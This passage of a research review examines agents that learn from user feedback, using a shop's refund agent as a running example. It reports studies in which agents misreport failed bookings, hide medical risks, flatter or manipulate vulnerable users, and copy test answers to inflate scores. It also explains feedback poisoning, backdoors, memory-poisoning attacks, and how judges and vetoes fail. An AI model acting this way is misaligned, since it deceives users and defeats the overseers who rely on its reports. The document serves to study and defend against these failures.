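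The booking experiment is close to the shop's situation. A simulated user asked the agent to reserve a table, but the reservation tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to rate the agent badly for mentioning the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, it tried to discourage the user from taking the trip or kept asking for details as if the tool had worked.

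In another experiment, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a medicine that protected a transplanted organ. The simulation gave users who did it a good experience and a better mood, which raised their later ratings. The agent learned to leave out the dangers, and more users made the harmful choice. This goes beyond agreeing with users, because the agent changed what they did in a way that raised its own ratings.

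Because it seems unrealistic that everyone would reward such behavior, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable" in a therapy-like setting, meaning that these users gave good ratings when the agent encouraged them to do harmful things. The agent could read notes about each user's personality, and it learned to encourage harm with the gameable users and behave properly with the rest. In one demonstration, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The agent praised the user described as independent for facing the problem, and told the one described as gullible that his staff and family were to blame.

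The reward favors this targeting because an agent that can tell the two groups apart doesn't have to give up approval from either, as it would if it treated everyone alike. In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and similar targeting emerged when the only clue to which ones was a subtle difference in their first message or in how they responded to the agent's first answer. The agent found some of these clues harder to use.

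Targeting vulnerable users also hides the problem from anyone who looks at averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than before training.

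Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of dropping them. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best.

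In the booking experiment, the vetoes stopped the agent from lying about reservations, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass and mentioned that subtitles might be tiring. When the tool failed, the agent agreed and suggested starting with a trailer. A judge reading that reply sees a reasonable opinion. In the therapy setting, the veto removed clearly harmful cases, but the agent still became harmful by training on borderline ones that passed. Screening failed in a similar way in the programming experiments described earlier.

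The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, so the results show what an agent learns if some people give such feedback, but not how many people do. They cite a supporting study by Wen and colleagues, in which real people came to trust a model's wrong answers after it had trained on human ratings. The model the researchers trained was also small and is now old. A stronger one might start out more honest, but it would be better at recognizing which users it could influence.

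### Sycophancy in newer models

Recent models do well on short tests for sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models with simple probes, such as a false premise or a user's objection to a correct answer. The models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompt, which suggests the tests have become too easy.

The results differ in longer arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in and adapts each objection to the tested model's last reply. A tested model "collapsed" if it asserted the user's false belief as a general truth. The table shows how many of 100 conversations had ended in collapse after 5 turns and after 25.

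| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In two to eight of the collapses in the conversations about facts, the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Between 25 and 51 of the conversations about facts had collapsed within five turns. An angry customer can easily send that many messages, though few real customers would argue for 25 turns.

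When models gave in to users, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analyzed cases where the researchers could read it. For example, one user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its answer endorsed the claim without the correction. Better knowledge would not have prevented this, because the correct position was already in the reasoning. The study doesn't show whether training on approval caused the behavior. The researchers compared three versions of one small model, but the version without such training was too unresponsive for a fair comparison.

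Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the third scored about the same as the first.

Market pressure may make this worse, depending on how much flattery users want. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' behavior more often than people did, by an average of 49 percentage points. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering AI about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

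*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that making a chatbot more sycophantic can lower its ratings. The study's 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investments and donations, with advice from either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

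The two experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Cheng's participants preferred a flattering AI to one told not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred an ordinary amount of flattery to a large amount. Users may like a moderate level best, in which case training on their ratings would pull a model towards that level instead of making it ever more flattering. But that level could still be too high for good advice, and a limit on obvious flattery doesn't protect users from lies they don't notice.

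### Pressing an agent for a higher score

An agent can exploit feedback without learning from it. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents, whose weights stayed fixed, on 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices. Each agent had to build a model to make the predictions. Its folder contained test questions with the answers, and its results on them were the "public score". A simulated user saw only this score and demanded improvement for up to 30 rounds, while the researchers also measured performance on a hidden test.

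Agents exploited the visible answers in 403 of 1,326 runs (the paper's conclusion gives 462). This happened on every task, and only one agent never did it. Most often, agents copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them. In one run, on a task about recognizing Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and got a perfect public score but a hidden score of zero. The user would have seen only the public score, and if a company trained on that user's satisfaction, it would teach the agent to copy answers.

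Agents that performed better on the hidden tests exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. A language model identified the exploits, and a check against human reviewers suggests that it missed more exploits than it falsely reported.

The researchers tested how the user's tone affected four of the agents on three tasks. By the fifth round, a quarter of the runs with a polite user contained an exploit, compared with three quarters of the runs with an insistent user who wrote things like "This still is not enough!!!" Performance on the hidden test was also much worse with the insistent user. Abusive language led to fewer early exploits than insistence, but hidden-test performance was no better.

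Some of this may not count as cheating, since the user asked for a higher score and the default instructions didn't forbid using the answers. When the researchers told the agents to treat the answers as a held-out test, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 100% to 75%. When they explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, it fell to 8.3%, or one run in 12. With so few runs the exact figure is unreliable, but the drop is large. Much of the behavior seems to have happened because the rule was unstated, as with the permission checkers that Yang and colleagues studied. Under the milder held-out test instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the wording during the character-recognition task, decided not to train on the answers, and copied them into its predictions anyway.

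## What happens over weeks of learning

Each round of labels affects which attempts the judge sees in the next round, so an early mistake can grow. If a false accept teaches the shop's agent to end conversations before issuing the refund, more of the next day's conversations will end that way, giving the judge more chances to repeat its mistake. Correct labels can also build on each other.

Few studies have followed agents learning from feedback for more than a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this over longer periods with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the software fine-tuned a small adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent lessons from earlier nights, and the agent used the updated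 adapter the next day. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, which the paper calls lives, for up to a year each.

Most of them took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the 0.6B model had up to 15 steps to find and buy what a customer asked for. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchase matches the request. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests it never trained on. The model averaged about 13 before any training, and the table shows its average after 14 days.

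| Judge | What the judge uses | Score on day 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose to give, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and the purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Its own steps, the purchase and what the user wrote | 23 |
| None | Nothing, because the model never trained | 14 |

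With the true outcome as judge, the score reached 62 within a week and held. The self-judging runs also improved quickly at first, but all nine scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. Kongsilp then did five year-long runs with the self-judge that was given the user's words. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. In a single year-long run with the true outcome as judge, the score stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Three adapter designs meant to limit forgetting did not stop the decline in the self-judging runs.

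The model learned almost nothing except to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After 14 days of learning from the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying. A few good lessons can teach such a simple habit and a few bad ones can undo it, so harder skills may be slower to learn and to lose.

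Part of the gap may come from extra training rather than from the judge. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and if that succeeded, the model also trained on the contrast between the two attempts. The true-outcome runs had no second tries, so they didn't get this extra training.

### Why self-judging gets worse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in mathematics. The researchers rewarded a 1.7B-parameter model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. At first it did as well as a model trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward it gave itself kept rising. Better settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Even with the most stable combination, it came after about 1,000 updates.

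He et al. argue that such rewards can only make a model surer of answers it already prefers. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more certain of its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The danger grows with the number of problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from their finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more. Some of a model's weights affect its answers to every problem, for example by making one number a likelier answer in general. With N problems, each problem's own preference gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared weights collect the signal from all of them. Ding estimates the number of problems at which the shared preference wins as

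N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and G is larger when the model is less certain at the outset. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. Above it, the model ends up giving every problem the same answer and awarding itself full marks. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction did prevent the collapse. The theory's forecasts for individual runs of that network, however, were right no more often than a forecast of collapse every time.

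The shopping agent reviewed each purchase instead of taking a vote, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But training changed its judge along with its behavior too. In the self-judging runs, between 17% and 47% of the lessons came from failed purchases. Among those runs, the share of lessons from failed purchases didn't clearly separate the good runs from the bad, so Kongsilp's data don't establish what caused the decline.

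### Polite failures and scarce lessons

Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a small model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the result. Its weights stayed fixed while the agent trained. When users reacted plainly to the outcome, runs with this judge averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging in the same experiment.

The next experiment used more realistic users, some of whom gave up politely. On the first night of one run, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reader gave this conversation the top score with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs, the agent learned from one, two or three such failures on the first night. Its performance fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55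 and 57.

In the three collapsed runs, the loop reinforced itself. A model that has learned not to buy fails more often, some of those failures still get polite thanks, and the model learns from them the next night. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of everything the models learned from in those runs.

A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. These results are somewhat inflated because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the earlier failure and put an almost identical reaction in its labelling guide.

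Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp then extended the experiment to 60 days:

| Judge | Day 14 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True outcome (average) | 63 | – | 62 |
| Stricter reader (the four runs that didn't collapse) | 53–60 | 36–44 | 9–22 |

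The four runs declined even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 with the true-outcome judge. Having few lessons probably does not explain the decline by itself, because earlier runs with even fewer kept their gains for 14 days. Repetition may have contributed, because the nightly training reused the latest 40 to 50 lessons. At two lessons a day, each stayed in use for about three weeks, compared with about two nights at 20 a day. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help separate these explanations, but nobody has run that test.

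Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 runs with any version of the reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those scored between 0 and 3 on day 14. Of the other 13, only one scored below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

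### When customers thank the agent for failing

Kongsilp's last experiment used the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customers. WebShop's simulated users knew whether they had received the right product, but these customers couldn't see the database used to judge whether the agent succeeded. The agent served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days, and the tests also covered telecom, which it never practiced.

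The stricter reader interpreted these customers accurately, but the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations it accepted. In one, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect, and the conversation became a training example. The table shows the share of test tasks that the 1.7B model completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs for each judge.

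| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |

Before this training, Kongsilp had compared the reader's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. Dividing the share of successes accepted by the share of failures accepted gives the factor in the earlier odds formula:

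| Kind of request | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 0.44 | 8.3 |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | −0.24 | 0.2 |

The same reader therefore gives useful labels for retail and harmful ones for airlines. One likely reason is that some airline requests should be refused. Few customers thank the agent for a refusal, but a customer whose request it mishandles may leave happy. From a starting airline success rate of 25%, the formula predicts a fall to about 6% after one round and 1% after two, consistent with the drop to 2%.

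For retail, it predicts a rise from 11% to 51% in one round, but the rate fell to 3%. Airline and retail lessons trained the same adapter, so airline failures could also damage retail work. If the agent served two retail customers for every airline customer, the acceptance rates imply that failed airline conversations would make up about half of all accepted lessons. These acceptance rates rest on very few cases. The test sizes imply that the reader accepted about 1 of 16 airline successes and 13 of 44 airline failures, so even the negative sign could be due to chance. For retail, it accepted about 7 of 14 successes and 6 of 98 failures.

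It is harder to explain why the 0.6B model's airline and retail scores didn't change, since it also learned from 80% failures. Kongsilp thinks they held steady because the model learned so little, but it took in 2.4 lessons a day, almost as many as the larger model's 2.6.

Some scores fell even when the lessons were correct. When the true outcome was used as the judge, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger model's overall score fell, and telecom scores fell in all six true-outcome runs across the two model sizes. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reviews other studies in which training on a model's own feedback or on scalar feedback weakened skills outside the target while the target score kept rising. A shop's agent could likewise lose skill at disputes if most of its accepted lessons came from easy refunds.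 But the τ²-bench experiment had only three runs per condition and no run without training, and changes of less than about 10 points within one kind of task are within its noise.

### Dissatisfied users leave

Kongsilp's simulated users all came back the next day, whatever the agent had done. Real customers can leave, and their complaints disappear from the data. Suppose the shop has 700 business customers, 90% of them satisfied, and 300 first-time shoppers, 40% of them satisfied (invented numbers). Overall satisfaction is 75%. If a random half of the first-time shoppers leave, it rises to 81%, although the agent hasn't improved.

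Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe what happens when developers keep retraining on whoever remains. For each group of users, the expected number in the next round is

λ′ = λ × ν(R) + b

where λ is the current number, b is the number of newcomers, and ν(R) is the share who stay, which falls as the group's error rate R rises. If 1,000 people join each group every month, and 90% of one group and 80% of the other stay, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. A model retrained on this data has reason to favor the larger group. If that moves the shares who stay to 92% and 70%, the groups head for 12,500 and about 3,300, and the smaller one supplies only a fifth of the data.

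A gap can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of the same size got similar, high accuracy at first. Random fluctuations then gave the model slightly less data from one group, retraining favored the other, and after 500 rounds the group with less data had almost vanished from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that the gap can widen this way even when developers train under a fairness rule, such as equalizing the rate of positive decisions between groups.

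Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a remedy, distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight to the examples a model handles worst. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to type tweets with different autocomplete systems and then say whether they would keep using the system. For tweets drawn from a collection of African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulated user base, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the majority dialect.

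The researchers simulated the long-term effects from the survey answers, though, rather than repeatedly retraining a system as real users left. Their remedy could also backfire, because a mislabelled example can look much like one from a group for which the model performs badly.

### Users who stay change their behavior

People learn how to work with a system as they use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

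A judge that treats interruptions as failures would therefore rate the agent lower as its users gain experience. Many interruptions are also weak evidence about quality. In 7% of cases, users stopped the agent because they already had enough help to continue, and in 5% because they had changed the requirements. Anthropic grouped users by experience, so some of the difference may come from which users keep using the agent rather than from changes in individual users' behavior.

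Some people adapt their feedback on purpose. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their taste. Those told that it learned mostly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned from listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they adjust their behavior on real platforms, and some ignore songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones. Most of the 100 people surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) also reported choosing what to interact with in order to shape their recommendations.

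These people just want better service, but their feedback no longer means what the developers assume. If the shop's customers find out that writing "this didn't help" brings a person into the chat, they may write it before the agent has had a chance to help.

An agent also limits what people can react to. If the shop's agent starts offering store credit before a bank refund, more customers will accept the credit, and the next model may learn that customers prefer it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes this problem in recommenders that learn from choices an earlier recommender influenced. Users became more alike, and those who became most alike tended to get less value from the system. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated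 retraining with Amazon shopping data. Individual customers bought a wider variety of products, but demand as a whole became concentrated on a few popular ones, which a developer who looked only at individual customers' histories would have missed.

### Whether the loop settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model when the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough and the training problem meets certain mathematical conditions.

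Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. In the simplest version, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. If f* is the video's quality, f the current prediction and f′ the prediction after retraining, then

f′ = (α × f* + β × f) / (1 + δ)

where α is the effect of quality on watch time, β is the effect of the prediction itself, and δ is an optional penalty on large predictions. Suppose quality earns a video 2 minutes of watch time and every predicted minute adds another half minute. Without a penalty, a first prediction of 10 minutes becomes 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and settles at 4. A first prediction of zero ends at 4 as well, so the starting error disappears.

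If every predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes instead, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at 2.5 minutes, and those for a video whose quality earns only 1 minute settle at 1.25. These predictions are wrong in absolute terms but still rank the videos correctly by quality. Hardt proves that a *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, can determine the ranking in this way even when the model's own influence is much larger.

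The ranking is safe only if the model influences every item equally. For example, a good video might get 2 minutes of watch time on its own, plus 0.2 minutes for every minute the model predicts, while a worse video gets 1 minute plus 0.8 for every predicted minute. Without a penalty, they settle at 2.5 and 5 minutes, so the worse video ranks first. Flattery might give some of an agent's answers a similar advantage.

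Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of fresh, correct data and their own output. If 10% of each round's data is fresh, the model's error shrinks by a tenth every round, and about 12% of it is left after 20 rounds. With no fresh data, the error never shrinks. This suggests that a modest, regular supply of checked outcomes could keep an agent on course, as an occasional perfect judge helped in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. But the calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and it doesn't cover an agent that judges which of its own outputs to learn from.

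Real agents may not settle either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, when a model's influence is strong or the training problem lacks the required shape. The second condition applies to language models.

A stable signal also may not reflect the true outcome. For example, customers don't complain about refunds that are too large, whichever agent issues them, so retraining on complaints could settle on that bias instead of correcting it.

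## Deliberately false feedback

Most of the errors described so far were accidental. *Feedback poisoning* means giving deliberately false feedback to change what a system learns. A fraudster might want the shop's agent to approve refunds without a return, or a supplier might want it to recommend the supplier's lamps.

The attacker has no access to the training software or the weights and has to work through channels that are open to customers, employees or outsiders. These examples are invented:

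| What the attacker controls | Example | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests and ratings | A fraudster clicks thumbs-up whenever the agent says that no return is needed | Weights |
| Edits | A dishonest employee adds a link to a fake payment page to the agent's emails | Weights or stored examples |
| Text that the agent may remember | A supplier hides an instruction to favor its lamps in a product sheet | Memory |

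The hidden instruction can enter the same memory as lessons from real corrections and have the same effect, even though it isn't strictly feedback, since it contains no assessment of what the agent did.

### Approving false answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can teach a model false answers just by rating its responses. The attacker phrases requests so that the model gives a false answer some of the time, and then approves the false answers. The model must give the false answer only some of the time because training can't reinforce an answer it never gives and can do little to reinforce one it always gives. In the researchers' tests, three models gave the false answer in 43% to 68% of attempts.

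To measure the effect on learning, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. They mostly used KTO, a method that trains on ratings of individual answers. In the first experiment, the attacker had direct access to the training data and could pair an ordinary question with a false answer and label it good. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. These figures are an upper bound, because ordinary users can't write training examples.

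The results for an attacker with an ordinary user's access were lower and much less even:

| What the attacker promoted | False option chosen, out of two | False or insecure open answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A made-up animal | 65% (5% before training) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so 53% doesn't show a strong preference for the insecure code. The open answers are closer to real use, and the false facts hardly appeared in them, even when the researchers raised the poisoned share to 40% of up to 5,000 examples. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

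Insecure code was easier to promote than the made-up animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the feedback only had to make it do so more often, whereas the animal contradicted what the model had learned. Similarly, an attacker would probably find it easier to teach the shop's agent to skip a check it already sometimes skips than to teach it a new returns policy.

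The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The researchers report 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 65%.

Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in any of the KTO experiments on false facts, so a developer who checked only such scores before releasing the model would have missed the attack.

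### Poisoned edits

An edit gives an attacker more control than a rating does, because the attacker writes the text that the system learns from. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this earlier in *FDI*, using two code-suggestion systems that they built themselves from published designs.

The first system kept its weights fixed and stored users' corrected code as examples for later prompts. Simple quality filters rejected code with syntax errors and corrections that changed more than 25 characters, but 88 of 94 malicious corrections were still stored. When other users made similar requests, the system often retrieved one of these corrections, but it produced what the attacker wanted in only 0.6% to 8.8% of cases.

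The second system repeatedly fine-tuned a small model, with 350 million parameters, on users' edits. The researchers planted three *backdoors*, which are behaviors that appear only when a request contains a particular trigger. One made the model suggest an outdated, insecure encryption setting after a common programming comment. Nine poisoned samples out of 85,082 were enough to make the backdoors work in 21% to 69% of attempts.

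Whether the backdoors lasted depended on how many false edits the attacker had made. In another experiment, the researchers poisoned only the first of five updates:

| Poisoned share of the first update | Success after the first update | Success after four clean updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 22–79% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 91–99% | 0–3% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 31–96% |

A small attack therefore faded if the attacker stopped. Poisoning the fifth update as well restored the backdoors, so an attacker who keeps using the product could renew the attack after each update.

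### Why a small share can be enough

Honest feedback from millions of users may not outweigh a few hundred false ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a similar problem in the text used to train models from scratch. They planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

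The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These attackers wrote the training data directly, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive later safety training. Their results therefore don't show that 250 thumbs-up would change a commercial product. But Hillel and colleagues saw a similar effect with ratings. After training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, their model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

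They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't push back. The Youden index, J, helps to show why this matters. Suppose that n honest ratings and a false ones concern the same kind of request, that honest raters are always right, and that attackers always rate the opposite way. If both groups see the same mix of answers, a success gets a good label with probability n/(n + a) and a failure with probability a/(n + a), so

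J = (n − a) / (n + a)

Ratings of other requests don't appear in the formula. Suppose the shop collects 100,000 ratings a month, but only 40 honest ones concern gift cards. Adding 60 false ratings on gift cards, about 0.06% of the total, would make J for gift cards −0.2, and training on these labels would push the agent towards failure. For lamps, with 4,000 honest ratings, 60 false ones would leave J at 0.97. A backdoor is the extreme case: if no honest user writes the trigger phrase, n is zero and J is −1.

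Even so, the model needs enough poisoned examples to learn from, as the failed attack with 100 documents shows. Later training on clean data can also weaken an attack, even if the data is about other things. This happened to the smaller attacks in Sun's experiments, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

### False memories

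Honest entries can protect a memory in much the same way. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. An attacker with an ordinary account tried to make it return one patient's data when someone asked about another. When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. Adding six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, lowered the rates to 7% and 0%. The study used only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An agent is probably most vulnerable when its memory is new or when the attacker picks a subject nobody else has asked about.

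In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and five memory systems. They added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, such as an email the agent read, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. When all the tasks were of the same kind, such as banking, the agent followed the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. An automated search for more effective wording raised the range to 9% to 46%.

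The rates were much lower, between 0% and 5%, when the tasks came from four different fields and the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. But a low rate can still do damage over a long series of tasks. With one memory system, the agent obeyed the instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the runs.

False memories can also multiply. An agent that follows a planted instruction may store a record of what it did, and later retrieve both that record and the original instruction. Yang and colleagues point out that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established practice. At the shop, one forged message about where to send invoices could lead the agent to store several records of sending them there.

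In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead hides false claims about the user, such as a preference for one brand, in a document. GPT-5.5 stored such claims in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant and stored only 15 of the 200 claims meant to change how it acts. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory in a later conversation, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The 60% to 89% range excludes cases where the assistant didn't store or didn't retrieve the claim, so the overall risk is lower.

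### From experiments to real products

The experiments with ratings and edits probably overstate how easily an attacker could change a large commercial model. The models were small, and Hillel's team assembled its training examples with a script instead of collecting ratings from real accounts, then used training software that accepted every rating. Companies may select which conversations to learn from, combine ratings with other rewards as OpenAI does, or put a preference model between the ratings and the agent. Hillel's team acknowledges that it could not evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems.

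Filtering is also difficult. Sun and colleagues tried three published methods for detecting poisoned data. The most sensitive method caught at best 55% of the inserted text, and only about one in a thousand of its detections was correct. It would have discarded 46% of clean feedback. The researchers estimate that about ten accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 participating users, if every account contributes equally and the system behaves like theirs.

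Evidence of real attempts to poison memory is clearer. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional memories. Many were built into buttons that offered to summarize a web page. A user who clicked one also unknowingly asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free software for making such buttons was available.

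Microsoft also showed that such a link could add a website to an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source, but it did not measure how many of the 50 prompts worked or whether any user received worse advice. The results varied between assistants, and some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The investigation therefore confirms that companies try to poison the memories of current products, but not that these attempts have harmed users. It doesn't cover ratings or training.

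In 2016 Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch because users had provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Tay learned from false feedback, because many of the messages only repeated users' words on request, and it isn't publicly known whether Tay had learned to repeat users or Microsoft had built this in.

Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a company's ratings had been poisoned. They can't see the training data, and one bad answer doesn't show whether the model learned it from an attacker, honest users or its original training.

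### When honest users share a mistake

Training software receives a request, an answer and a label, but not the rater's motive. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers sincerely believe a refund should be the list price even if they used a discount code, and rate the agent accordingly. If the other 40% rate correctly, J for these refunds is −0.2, the same as in the attack on gift cards.

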